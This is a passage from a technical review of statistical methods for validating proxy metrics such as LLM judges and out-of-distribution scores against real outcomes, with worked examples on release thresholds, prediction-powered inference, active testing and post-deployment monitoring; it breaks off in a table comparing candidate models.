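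### A rule for releasing changes without an experiment

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, gives the example of a team that wants to change an AI customer-support agent, perhaps by rewriting its instructions. A judge scores the agent's replies on a fixed set of tasks. The team ultimately cares about the share of customers whose problem is solved without a transfer to a human or another request within seven days. It wants to know when a better judge score justifies releasing a change without an A/B test.

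Teams usually validate an automated judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels or by checking that it ranks models as people do. Neither method tests whether the product changes that raised the judge's score most also helped customers most. This property is called trial-level surrogacy, with each product change treated as a trial. Schultzberg proves that neither trial-level surrogacy nor Prentice's condition implies the other.

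To check for it, a team needs records of past changes that include their effects on both the score and the outcome. Both effects are estimates, and their sampling noise makes the relation look weaker than it is:

observed R² = κ_S · κ_Y · true R²

Each κ is the variance of the true effects divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. In Schultzberg's example, the true effects on the judge's score have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, so κ_S = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The true effects on customers have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.3 points, so κ_Y = 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. A true R² of 0.6 therefore appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

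The team knows the standard errors, so it can correct for this by subtracting the noise variances from the observed variances before calculating R². In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and noise as large as the true variation, the correction reduced the typical error in R² from 0.37 to 0.17.

The correction assumes that the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. If the team calculated the score and the outcome from the same customer sessions, a lucky sample could improve both. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors made a true R² of 0.6 look like 0.98. The records can also be misleading if the team tested only changes that had already scored well. The scores then vary so little that subtracting the noise can remove more variation than the data contain. In one example, the estimated R² was 1.

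Once the team has these estimates, it can set a threshold for releasing a change. If the true effects follow a bivariate normal distribution, the threshold is

s* = μ_S + (z · √v − μ_Y) · A / Ω

Here μ_S and μ_Y are the average effects of past changes on the score and the outcome, and Ω is the covariance of the true effects. A is the variance of the observed effects on the score, including noise, and v is the variance that remains in the outcome effect once the team knows the observed score effect. The value of z depends on the risk the team accepts that a released change doesn't help customers, and is 1.28 for a risk of 10%. With the numbers in the example,

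s* = 0.5 + (1.28 × 0.216 − 0.05) × 5 / 0.465 ≈ 2.94

The team would release a change that raises the judge's score by at least 2.94 points, drop one that lowers it by at least 3.02, and run an A/B test on everything in between. Under this rule, it would release 14% of changes, drop 6%, and still need to test the other 80%. The threshold falls to 1.85 points if the true R² is 0.9, and rises to 5.18 if the standard error of the score doubles.

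These figures assume that the team knows the true averages and variances. When the team has to estimate them, the rule can exceed its risk limit. With a 5% limit, the share of released changes that didn't help exceeded the limit in 20% of simulations with 100 past changes and in 6% of those with 400.

### Why different kinds of change should not be pooled

A team with few records might combine different kinds of change, such as edits to the instructions and replacements of the whole model. Schultzberg shows how this can create a relation that exists in neither group. Suppose that within each of two classes, the effects on the score and the outcome are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. In one class both effects average −3, and in the other both average +3. In the combined data, each variance is 1 + 9 = 10 and the covariance is 9, so

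R² = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81

The score distinguishes the two classes but doesn't predict which changes within a class are good. In a less extreme simulation, R² was 0.72 in one class, 0.02 in the other and 0.27 for the two combined. Schultzberg applied the combined rule to the weaker class with a risk limit of 5%. The rule released 9.8% of the changes, and 10.6% of those didn't help. A rule fitted to that class alone would have required a gain of 13.5 points and sent every change to an A/B test.

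In Schultzberg's view, the extreme case of this mistake is comparing an evaluation with human preferences across very different models. Large differences in ability can make an evaluation look valid even if it doesn't show whether a small update made one model better or worse.

*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, reports that participants generally agreed that combined surrogates work well only among experiments of the same class. One participant described a product where users' activity after seven days predicts their activity after 60 days. A team could raise seven-day activity by sending a notification every seven days, but it would then no longer be a useful predictor of 60-day activity.

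Teams therefore need to define their classes before estimating anything. Even then, a class can contain an unrecognised mixture of groups. When Schultzberg drew a fifth of the changes in a class from a hidden group with a weaker relation, the estimated R² was nearly right, but 26% of the released changes didn't help, which exceeded the 10% limit.

### A test on newspaper-style headlines

Schultzberg tried the rule on public records from Upworthy, a US media site that had run randomised tests of different headlines for the same article. After exclusions, 183 headline changes remained. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline from 0 to 100 for how clearly it told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

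The corrected R² was 0.023. Noise can't explain such a low value, because Schultzberg estimated that noise would reduce the observed R² only to about 68% of the true value. The fitted threshold for using a new headline without an A/B test was a gain of 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so the rule approved no headlines on the rating alone.

The result is weak evidence about automated judges in general. A headline can attract clicks by being vague, so a clarity rating may be a poor proxy for clicks even if the model rates clarity well. The 183 changes also came from ten classes with only 9 to 27 changes each, too few to rule out a useful relation within one of them. The test does show that applying the rule can result in no approvals when the proxy is uninformative, even if both measurements are precise.

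### Four levels of validation at Meta

*proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework and software package that Meta uses for experiments, monitoring and choosing training data. The framework divides validation into four levels, each with several checks and remedies. The table gives one check and one remedy for each level.

| Level | Question | Diagnostic | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
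| Representativity | Do the labelled cases represent the population? | Effective sample size | Importance weighting |
| Unit | Does the proxy match the outcome for individual cases? | Calibration error | Recalibrating the scores |
| Estimate | Does the proxy give the right overall figure for one population? | Difference between the proxy and the labels | Prediction-powered inference |
| Domain | Does the relation hold across populations or experiments? | Variation in the relation beyond sampling noise | Wider prediction intervals |

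The effective sample size shows how much information remains after importance weighting. For weights wᵢ it is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Suppose 900 of 1,000 labelled accounts were flagged as suspicious, but flagged accounts make up only 9% of the population. Each flagged account gets a weight of 0.09/0.90 = 0.1, and each of the others gets 0.91/0.10 = 9.1. The effective sample size is 1,000²/8,290, or about 121, so the 1,000 labels give an estimate about as precise as 121 labels from a random sample would.

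Recalibration at the unit level can't fix a proxy that ranks cases poorly. A strictly increasing change to the scores preserves their order, and therefore the AUROC, so improving the ranking requires a better proxy.

Prediction-powered inference corrects a proxy's estimate for a whole population by adding the average difference (label minus proxy) on the labelled cases. For example, a proxy might estimate that 14% of all accounts are scams. If it estimates 12% on a representative sample where experts find 9%, the corrected estimate is 14 + (9 − 12) = 11%. The correction also has sampling noise, and Darmon and colleagues prove that it reduces the average squared error only if the proxy's bias is larger than the correction's standard error.

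The domain level is closest to shift-level validity. For this level, proxymate includes an adjustment from *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (Wilkins-Reeves, 2026). The method treats the proxy's bias in a new population as a random draw from the same distribution as its biases in earlier ones. It subtracts the average past bias from the new estimate and widens the confidence interval to account for variation in the past biases. It requires only summary figures from the earlier populations, but it fails if the new bias is unlike any of the earlier biases. With fewer than five earlier populations, proxymate marks its checks at this level as unreliable.

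### One approved proxy and one rejected

Darmon and colleagues' two detailed case studies are of Meta's own products. The researchers changed the published numbers to protect confidential data but kept the relative sizes and the qualitative conclusions, so the exact values deserve less weight than the pattern.

A financial-risk team wanted to know how experiments affected whether customers failed to pay, which takes more than 60 days to observe. A machine-learning model predicted the outcome immediately. Its predictions were imprecise for individual cases, but across 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, the predicted effects explained 82% of the variation in the measured effects, with a slope of 0.98. The predicted and measured effects had the same sign in 23 comparisons. In held-out comparisons, the predicted size of the effect was off by 0.84 on average, about twice the typical standard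 error of 0.41.

The team approved the proxy for deciding whether an effect was positive or negative, but not for measuring its size, and now uses it in about 300 experiments a year. The proxy disagreed with the measured outcome in four cases, or about one in seven. Some of these disagreements may come from noise in the measured outcome rather than mistakes by the proxy, but a safety evaluator would want to know which ones before accepting that rate.

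The other case study concerned the share of scam accounts on a messaging platform with more than a million accounts to classify. Experts had labelled about 42,000 of them, chosen from a review queue in which suspicious accounts were overrepresented. The candidate proxies were a larger programme of human review and two language-model classifiers.

The human reviews agreed well with the experts on the labelled accounts. After weighting to match the whole platform, however, the reviews caught only 17.3% of scam accounts, and the two classifiers caught 31.6% and 30.1%. The experts' unweighted labels put the share of accounts that were scams at 31.9%, compared with 3.0% after weighting. Prediction-powered inference lowered the human reviews' estimate of this share from 13.9% to 10.7%, still more than three times the weighted figure, because the method assumes that the labelled accounts are representative.

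The team rejected all three proxies. The labelled accounts had also failed the check on effective sample size, so the weighted figures, including the 3.0% and the low detection rates, are uncertain. The team can't be sure how bad the proxies are, but it has no good evidence that any of them works. Labelling more of the accounts that the review queue leaves out would fix this.

Two of the six applications that Darmon and colleagues describe ended with every candidate proxy rejected. In one of these, which concerned advertising quality, the rejection prevented Meta from deploying a personalisation model trained on biased outcomes. One of the four approved proxies needed an adjustment first. Several teams chose a proxy that fitted their existing software over one that performed better statistically.

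### Scoring direction and fragility

Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes a single reliability score for a proxy. It combines the correlation ρ between the proxy effects and outcome effects across experiments with two other quantities. Directional accuracy (DA) is the share of experiments in which both effects have the same sign. The fragility rate (FR) is the share of user groups in which the proxy effect has the opposite sign to the overall effect on the outcome. The score is

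R = 0.6 · (ρ + 1)/2 + 0.2 · DA + 0.2 · (1 − FR)

Fragility is worth checking in safety evaluation because a proxy can look good overall and still mislead for some groups. But Amudala's definition is flawed because it compares the proxy in each group with the overall outcome instead of the group's own. If a change helps most users and harms one group, a proxy that correctly shows the harm counts as fragile in that group. He chose the overall outcome because a team usually makes one decision for all users. An evaluator looking for hidden harm should compare the proxy with the outcome in the same group.

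He tested the score on data from Criteo, an advertising company, and KuaiRec, a collection of records from a short-video platform. The table shows some of the results, with the correlations converted back to the usual −1 to 1 scale.

| Data and proxy | Correlation | Directional accuracy | Fragility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo, early visits | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| Criteo, early watch time | −0.16 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
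| Criteo, rebuffering rate | 0.16 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| KuaiRec, early session starts | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Amudala reports that decisions made with the best proxy matched those made with the true outcome in 98.4% of experiments on average. But the true outcome favoured release in all 50 Criteo experiments and 29 of the 30 KuaiRec ones, so releasing every change regardless of the data would have matched just as often. Choosing by correlation alone selected the same proxy, with the same success rate.

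The second row shows how a useless proxy can get a high score. Early watch time had a slightly negative correlation with the outcome. It still scored 0.65, more than the best proxy on KuaiRec, because the effects on both were always positive. Directional accuracy is informative only if the past experiments include a reasonable number of harmful changes.

Amudala also simulated the 50 Criteo experiments by randomly dividing the users of one advertising trial, so the treatment was the same in all of them and its true effect should hardly vary. The correlation of 0.42 probably arises because groups that happened to contain more interested users had both more visits and more purchases. *Evaluating for the long term* calls this correlated measurement error, and Schultzberg's noise correction fails when it is present. Amudala acknowledges that real experiments with different treatments would be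 a stronger test, and that some of the sign changes in small groups may be due to chance.

### Requirements for a detector that checks another system

Software engineers and safety researchers had already asked for stricter validation of OOD detectors. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues pointed out that a detector often serves as the safety check on a neural network but is itself machine-learned. Its task is usually defined as finding inputs that "differ significantly" from the training data, which they consider too ambiguous for a safety argument.

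One proposal sets two requirements for a detector that screens a network's inputs. The detector should accept only inputs from the conditions the system is meant to work in, and it should reject every input on which the network is uncertain. Engineers can test the two requirements separately. A detector that rejected everything would meet both, so engineers would also have to limit how many good outputs it may discard.

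Cheng and colleagues identify three practical problems:

- **Finding a suitable sample.** The test data should include conditions outside the intended ones. A carmaker could collect them for a year from cars in which the system only assists the driver, before allowing it to drive by itself under narrower conditions.
- **Deciding when the network is uncertain.** Its own confidence may be wrong. Engineers could instead make small random changes to an input and see whether the network's answer changes.
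- **Describing the intended conditions.** A detector is unlikely to tell whether an image comes from Munich or another German city, so a description in terms of weather or the appearance of pedestrians is easier to test than a geographical limit.

Their article is a short proposal without experiments, so it doesn't show that any existing detector can meet these requirements.

### Comparing the proposals

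| Proposal | Data needed | What passing shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schultzberg | Effects of many past changes of one class on the proxy and the outcome, with standard errors | A large enough gain on the proxy carries a limited risk that the outcome doesn't improve | New classes of change, and how large a loss could be |
| Darmon and colleagues | Labelled cases and proxy values for one population, or for several to test the domain level | The proxy agreed with the outcome at each level tested | Why they agreed, and whether the next population is similar |
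| Amudala | Past experiments with both measures and users' groups | The proxy usually had the right sign, and where it didn't | Whether approving everything would do as well |
| Cheng and colleagues | Labelled inputs from inside and outside the intended conditions | The model's error rate is low on inputs the detector accepts | Conditions missing from the sample |

The three proposals from 2026 come from product experiments, where a bad decision usually does less harm than in safety evaluation. A company can restore the old version of a support agent that becomes slightly less helpful, but a diagnostic model that starts to miss a disease may harm patients before anyone notices. Darmon and colleagues advise teams to use stricter thresholds for high-stakes decisions, but few changes may then pass. In Schultzberg's example, lowering the accepted risk from 10% to 1% would raise the threshold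 from 2.9 to 5.4 points, and only about 1.5% of changes would pass.

His rule also limits the probability of a loss but not its size. A change that lowers the outcome by 0.1 points counts the same as one that lowers it by 10. A safety evaluator would need to set the largest acceptable loss and limit the risk of exceeding it. That risk depends heavily on rare, extreme cases, which a normal distribution may describe badly.

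New situations are a problem for all of these methods. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) conclude that nobody can verify a language model as a surrogate for human participants in an A/B test when the treatment is truly novel, which is when the surrogate would be most useful. The same difficulty applies to a proxy meant to warn evaluators of unfamiliar shifts.

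### Validating an OOD score as an accuracy alarm

Suppose a hospital network uses one X-ray model at many sites, and a vendor proposes to monitor it with an out-of-distribution score. Each week, software would compare the average Mahalanobis distance of each site's scans with the average for the source data. The network would label scans and measure accuracy only after an alarm. To rely on the score, the network needs evidence that accuracy has fallen by no more than five percentage points whenever there is no alarm.

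*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) similarly defines an alarm as a test for an excessive loss of performance. Its criteria are a controlled rate of false alarms and a short average time to a correct alarm. The tests in the table combine these criteria with the other proposals.

| Test | Data needed | Could the OOD score pass? |
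|---|---|---|
| It detects changes in the inputs | Unlabelled scans from before and after known changes | Probably, if the changes affect the features it uses |
| The labelled scans represent each site | A random labelled sample and all unlabelled scans from each site | This depends on the sampling, not the score |
| The model's error rate is low on scans the score accepts | Labelled scans that the score accepted, from every site | Possibly, for sites like those sampled |
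| It gives an estimate of accuracy | Labelled scans from several shifts, to fit a line | Only after fitting, because the score has no units of accuracy |
| It tracks lost accuracy within a class of shifts | Labelled scans from many shifts of that class | Possibly, but the experiments on CT scans and materials give little encouragement |
| It works within patient groups | Enough labels for each group at each site | Possibly, but rare groups may have too few labels |
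| It improves on existing information | The same labelled shifts, with confidence and site records | Unknown until tested |
| It alarms soon after a harmful shift and rarely otherwise | Labelled scans from successive weeks, including harmless shifts | Unknown until tested |
| It detects a change in the correct labels | New labels | No |

A vendor is most likely to present results for the first test, because it needs no labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports such results for classifiers that detect harmful text. Its monitor detected a shift in 694 of 800 test cases, with false alarms in 2% to 10% of cases, depending on the classifier. These figures don't measure whether the classifiers had become less accurate.

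Judging an alarm requires first defining which shifts are harmful. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which tests models for tabular data, counts a shift as harmful if accuracy drops by more than sampling noise could plausibly explain, about 4.8 points for 1,280 inputs. An alarm for any smaller drop is a false alarm. In one dataset, accuracy rose by 9.5 points when a model moved from data about men to data about women, so an alarm would have been false even though the data had clearly changed.

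Under this definition, the size of drop that counts as harmful depends on the number of labels. With 50,000 labeled inputs, the same method would count a drop of 0.8 points as harmful. The hospital network should instead base its five-point limit on what patients can tolerate, and use the sample size only to decide how sure it can be that a site has exceeded that limit.

The most important test is whether the score tracks lost accuracy across past shifts of the same class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network has labelled scans from eight shifts:

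| Shift | Rise in average OOD score | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Software update A | 1 | 0 |
| Software update B | 2 | 0 |
| Software update C | 1 | 1 |
| Software update D | 2 | 1 |
| New hospital E | 6 | 3 |
| New hospital F | 7 | 3 |
| New hospital G | 6 | 9 |
| New hospital H | 7 | 9 |

R² is 0.60 across all eight shifts, but zero within the updates and zero within the new hospitals. The AUROC for telling the two harmful shifts from the six harmless ones is 0.83. The vendor could present the overall R² and the AUROC as evidence that the alarm works, even though an alarm set at a rise of 4 would sound at all four new hospitals and be right at two of them. The network would learn from it only that the model had moved to a new hospital, which the staff already know.

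*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) applies the principle from psychological testing that a new measure is worth adding only if it improves predictions made from the measures already available. The network should therefore predict each loss of accuracy from the type of shift and the change in the model's confidence, then check on held-out shifts whether adding the OOD score improves the predictions. In the invented data, adding the OOD score to the type of shift would not improve them, so the principle would exclude it.

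Real data would also be noisy. If the model is about 90% accurate and a hospital labels 100 scans, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 3 points. Suppose the true losses at new hospitals also have a standard deviation of 3 points. Even if the average OOD score were known exactly, a true R² of 0.60 would appear as 0.30. With 1,000 labelled scans per hospital, it would appear as about 0.55. The network could apply Schultzberg's correction, as long as it calculates the average score and the accuracy from different scans.

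More labels per hospital don't make up for having too few hospitals. Four new sites are fewer than the minimum of five that Darmon and colleagues set for their domain-level checks. Schultzberg's rule often exceeded its limit even with 100 past changes, far more than the four available here. The network could create more shifts by blurring scans or adding noise, but these shifts would be a separate class. Success on them would support an alarm for blur and noise, but not for new hospitals.

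The network could also use the score to accept or reject individual scans, as Cheng and colleagues suggest. To show with 95% confidence that the model's error rate on accepted scans is below 1%, the network would need to test the model on about 300 randomly chosen, labelled scans from the accepted group and find no errors. Scans from one hospital would support the claim only for that hospital.

Patient groups need separate checks because a large drop in accuracy for a small group barely changes the average. If children make up 5% of patients and the model's accuracy on their scans falls from 90% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by only two points. The alarm could not go off and still meet the five-point limit. The network would have to set a separate limit for children and collect enough labelled scans of children to test it.

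A new definition of pneumonia would not change any scan's OOD score, so no collection of past shifts can qualify the score for the last test in the table. The network would therefore have to label some scans even in weeks without an alarm.

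## Checking a proxy against a small labelled sample

The hospital network can also measure accuracy directly on the scans it has to label anyway, as long as it picks them at random.

### How many labels direct measurement needs

To estimate an accuracy of about p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs roughly

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

randomly chosen labels. At 90% accuracy and a margin of three percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384. The number hardly depends on how many scans the network processes, provided there are far more of them than labels. If a radiologist needs five minutes to label a scan, 384 scans take 32 hours.

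Detecting a five-point fall in accuracy may matter more to the network than knowing the exact accuracy. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, by Chen, Guo and Li (2026), gives the standard formula for such a test. The network needs about 400 labels for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, assuming it already knows the old accuracy precisely.

Estimating a low failure rate takes many more labels, because the margin of error has to shrink along with the rate. A margin of three percentage points is of little use for a model that fails on 1% of inputs. In the table, the margin is always 30% of the failure rate.

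| Failure rate | Margin (percentage points) | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 384 |
| 1% | 0.3 | about 4,230 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | about 42,600 |

Each of these samples would contain about 40 failures, and it is the number of failures that determines the precision.

The calculation also applies separately to every subgroup. If the model is 90% accurate in each of ten patient groups, a three-point margin in every group requires 3,840 labels in total. If children make up 5% of patients, a random sample would need about 7,680 scans to include 384 children. The network can avoid labelling most of those scans by using patients' recorded ages to sample children separately.

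### Prediction-powered inference

A proxy can reduce these numbers without replacing the labels. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the correction that Meta tried on its estimates of scam accounts. Let Y be 1 if the model is right about an input and 0 if it is wrong, and let f be the proxy's value for that input, such as the model's confidence. With N unlabelled and n labelled inputs,

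estimated accuracy = (average of f over the N) + (average of Y − f over the n)

The estimate is unbiased however bad the proxy is, as long as both samples come at random from the same population. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name difference estimator, as Mani, Xu and colleagues note in *No Free Lunch* (2025). Its variance is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

With plenty of unlabelled data, the first term is close to zero, so the precision depends on how much the proxy's error varies between inputs. If that error is always the same size, a few labels are enough to remove it.

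Correcting with a weak proxy can give a less precise estimate than using the labels alone. Suppose a language model answers 90% of questions correctly, and an automated judge passes 90% of the right answers and fails 70% of the wrong ones. The judge's verdict is correct 88% of the time, but the variance of the difference between label and verdict, Var(Y − f), is 0.116, while the variance of the labels, Var(Y), is 0.09. An evaluator who applied the full correction would need about 497 labels for a margin of error of three percentage points, compared with 384 without the judge.

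The remedy is to give the proxy a weight λ:

estimated accuracy = (average of Y over the n) + λ · [(average of f over the N) − (average of f over the n)]

Suppose people find 88% of 300 labelled answers correct. The judge passes 82% of the same 300 but 84% of the 50,000 unlabelled answers, which suggests the labelled sample was slightly harder than average by chance. With a weight of λ = 0.4, close to the best value for this judge, the estimate rises from 88% to 88.8%. A weight of 1 gives the original formula and an estimate of 90%, while at a weight of 0 the judge has no effect.

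At the best weight, the variance is

[Var(Y)/n] · [1 − ρ² · N/(n + N)]

where ρ is the Pearson correlation between the proxy and correctness across inputs. When N is much larger than n, the number of labels needed therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ². A proxy with a correlation of 0.5 reduces 384 labels to about 288, and one with a correlation of 0.9 reduces them to about 73. If only 1,000 unlabelled inputs were available, the second figure would be about 102.

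For yes-or-no verdicts, Chen and colleagues show how to calculate ρ from the judge's sensitivity, its specificity and the model's accuracy. The judge in the example has a correlation of 0.49, so at the best weight it reduces the number of labels needed by about a quarter. The reduction can be even smaller when failures are rare. If a model fails on 1% of inputs, a judge that catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the good outputs has a ρ² of only 0.13, because most of its flags are false alarms. It would reduce the number of labels needed from 4,230 to about 3,680.

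Because of the weight, the proxy doesn't need the right units or even the right sign. It needs to help distinguish right answers from wrong ones within the new data, so an OOD score can save labels if unusual inputs are misclassified more often. In the earlier example of two hospitals, average confidence rose while accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, yet at the new hospital confidence was always 0.97 for right answers and 0.93 for wrong ones. Confidence there correlates perfectly with correctness, and the best weight is 25. If eight of ten labelled scans were right, their average confidence would be 0.962, against 0.958 for all scans, and the estimate would be 0.80 + 25 × (0.958 − 0.962) = 0.70, which is the true accuracy. Real proxies are never this tidy, but the example shows that a proxy that is badly misleading without labels can still be very useful with a few.

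### What proxies save in model evaluation

A judge can help only so much with the most capable models. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge can cut the number of labels required by more than half. Suppose the model and the judge are each right 90% of the time, and the judge's only errors are failing correct answers. The judge's ρ² is then 0.44, which reduces the labels required from 384 to 213. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the savings were smaller than the theoretical limit.

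When an evaluator compares two models on the same inputs, the relevant correlation is between the difference in the judge's scores and the difference in the human scores. A judge's scores may correlate with human scores for each model because they track question difficulty, even if the judge can't tell which of two similar answers is better. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use the correlation of differences to choose between automatic metrics. They square it for every pair of systems and average the results. An average of 0.4 means that the metric saves about 40% of the human annotation. In their tests on six datasets from machine-translation competitions, scoring both systems on the same sentences was generally more efficient than using separate sentences.

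Rankings from small labelled samples are still uncertain. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used prediction-powered inference to rank language models with labels for 5% of the questions in each benchmark. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.77 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.79 on the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH. The 95% intervals for both correlations ran from about 0.45 to 0.9. An evaluator could use such a ranking to drop the weakest models, but not to choose among the best.

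High agreement between a judge and humans is a poor reason to skip the correction. In the simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uncorrected numeric scores were most likely to produce a false positive when the agreement statistic was in the range researchers call "almost perfect". The paper suggests that a judge is worth using in a corrected analysis if ρ² is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. The judge in the example above gave correct verdicts 88% of the time, but its ρ² of 0.24 is barely above the lower limit.

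### When the correction fails or adds error

The correction assumes that the proxy's average error is the same on the labelled and unlabelled samples, so both must come from the same population. At the hospital that adopted a broader definition of pneumonia, mean confidence was 0.89 and accuracy was 77%. Labels from the old hospital, where confidence matched accuracy, would give a correction of zero and leave the estimate at 89%. If a random sample were labelled under the new definition instead, the correction would average −12 points, bringing the estimate to the correct 77% on average. Prediction-powered inference can therefore handle concept shift, but only with labels collected after the shift.

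Labels from a review queue cause the same problem, as Meta's scam-account case showed. Darmon and colleagues distinguish between known weights, which come from sampling rates the evaluator set, and estimated weights, which someone has to estimate afterwards from the characteristics of the labelled cases. Known weights are correct by construction, but estimated weights can be wrong if the reviewers chose cases for reasons nobody recorded.

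Small samples create a different difficulty, because the evaluator has to estimate the best weight λ from the same few labels. Mani and colleagues calculated what this costs. If the proxy and the labels are normally distributed and unlabelled data are unlimited, weighting improves on the labels alone only if

|ρ| > 1/√(n − 2)

The correlation must exceed 0.24 with 20 labels, but only 0.05 with 384. With 20 labels, a useless proxy would raise the variance by about 5%. These thresholds are a rough guide because correctness is a yes-or-no outcome and so isn't normally distributed, though Mani and colleagues also derive exact results for other distributions.

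A more serious risk is overstating the precision of the estimate. The usual confidence interval ignores the error in the estimated weight, so it is always narrower than the interval from the labels alone, even when the estimate is less precise. In a test on protein data with a correlation of 0.81 and 20 labels, these intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Mani and colleagues recommend splitting the labels in half, choosing the weight on one half and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. This restored coverage to about that of the ordinary method, but it raises the required correlation to 0.35 with 20 labels. The software that accompanies *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 labels.

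### Choosing which items to label

Random sampling mostly selects inputs that the model gets right. Active testing instead uses a proxy to choose the inputs whose labels are likely to be most informative. *Active Testing* (2021) introduced the method under that name and reports much more precise estimates of accuracy from fewer labels.

Labelling mostly doubtful inputs would make the model look worse than it is, so the evaluator has to undo the selection with weights. If input i has a known probability πᵢ of being labelled, a simple unbiased estimate is

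estimated error = (1/N) · Σ (1 if wrong, 0 if right) / πᵢ

where the sum runs over the labelled inputs and N is the number of inputs in the whole set. An input with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 inputs. Prediction-powered inference belongs to the same family of methods, as Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026) explain in *Predictions as Surrogates*, with the same labelling probability for every input.

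Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans. The model has low confidence on 2,000 of them and is wrong about 42% of those. It has high confidence on the other 8,000 and is wrong about 2% of those, so its overall error rate is 10%. If the hospital labels 192 randomly chosen scans from each group, the model will be wrong on about 22% of the labelled scans. To correct for this, the hospital counts each low-confidence label as 10.4 scans and each high-confidence label as 41.7, which gives an estimate of 10% on average. The margin of error is 2.1 percentage points, compared with 3.0 if the hospital labelled 384 scans chosen at random from the full set. About 190 labels in total, split equally between the groups, would give a three-point margin.

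The method fails if the evaluator trusts the proxy too much. Suppose the hospital labelled 374 low-confidence scans and only ten high-confidence ones. Each of those ten would represent 800 scans, so finding one error among them would add eight points to the estimated error rate. The margin of error would be about seven points, more than twice that of a random sample. If the hospital labelled no high-confidence scans, no weighting could account for errors among them. Every input needs a reasonable chance of selection, because the most dangerous failures in the benchmarks were made with high confidence.

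Language models often lack a reliable confidence score for grouping the items. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (2026) therefore groups tasks by the similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical representations of their text. An evaluator may also use earlier labels to choose what to label next, for example by asking people to compare the two models that currently look closest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on prediction-powered evaluation assumes sampling does not depend on earlier answers, so adaptive collection needs methods designed for it.

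### Repeating the check after deployment

An evaluator who runs an ordinary 5% significance test every week will eventually get a false alarm. If the tests are independent and accuracy never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) presents tests that limit the false-alarm rate over the whole monitoring period, however often the evaluator checks. The tests are designed to detect a rise in the model's error rather than every change in the data. They also work when only some labels become available or when labels arrive late in batches.

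*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* adds a proxy to these tests. In each period, the evaluator labels a few inputs and uses another model, or the monitored model itself, to provisionally label many more. The method raises an alarm when the lower confidence limit for the average error since deployment exceeds the upper confidence limit for the original error by more than a set tolerance. The limit on false alarms holds however inaccurate the provisional labels are. Methods without labels can guarantee this only by assuming that the model is calibrated. In tests on images, language-model answers and radio signals, the combined method was more accurate and raised alarms sooner than monitoring with the evaluator's labels alone or without them.

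The guarantee applies to the average error rate since deployment, which can be slow to reflect a sudden failure. If a model's error rate is 10% for 40 weeks and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another 40 weeks to reach 15%. A hospital with a five-point tolerance would therefore need to monitor recent performance separately.

### When decisions depend on the proxy

Once an organisation acts on a proxy, it may stop collecting the labels that would show whether the proxy still works. Schultzberg points out that a team using his decision rule measures effects on customers only for the changes it still A/B tests. If high-scoring changes stop helping customers, the results of the remaining tests can stay the same.

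The same thing happens if a hospital accepts the model's answer when its confidence is high and has radiologists read the other scans. All new labels then come from low-confidence scans. Accuracy on the accepted scans could fall from 97% to 87% without changing any recorded result.

Schultzberg proposes sending a random share of approved cases for checking anyway. If the hospital accepts 10,000 scans a month and audits 2% of them, it gets 200 labels. At 97% accuracy, auditors would find about six errors, and at 87% about 26, a difference that is easy to detect. At 95% they would find about ten, and a rise from six to ten could easily be chance. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 97% to 95%, the hospital would need about 930 audits, or nearly five months of data at this rate. It should therefore base its audit rate on the smallest fall in accuracy it wants to detect and how quickly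 it needs to know.

The selection must be random, because radiologists who chose the scans would probably pick the doubtful ones. To estimate overall accuracy, the hospital would count each audited scan 50 times and each scan from the low-confidence group once. Rejected cases may need audits too, because a team that drops every change with a low score never learns how many would have helped.

### Choosing the best of many models

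Selection creates another bias, even when the proxy is right on average. Suppose a buyer compares five models:

| Model | True accuracy | Proxy's error (points) | Proxy's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | −3 | 81% |
| B | 82% | +1 | 83% |
| C | 81% | 0 | 81% |
| D | 80% | +6 | 86% |
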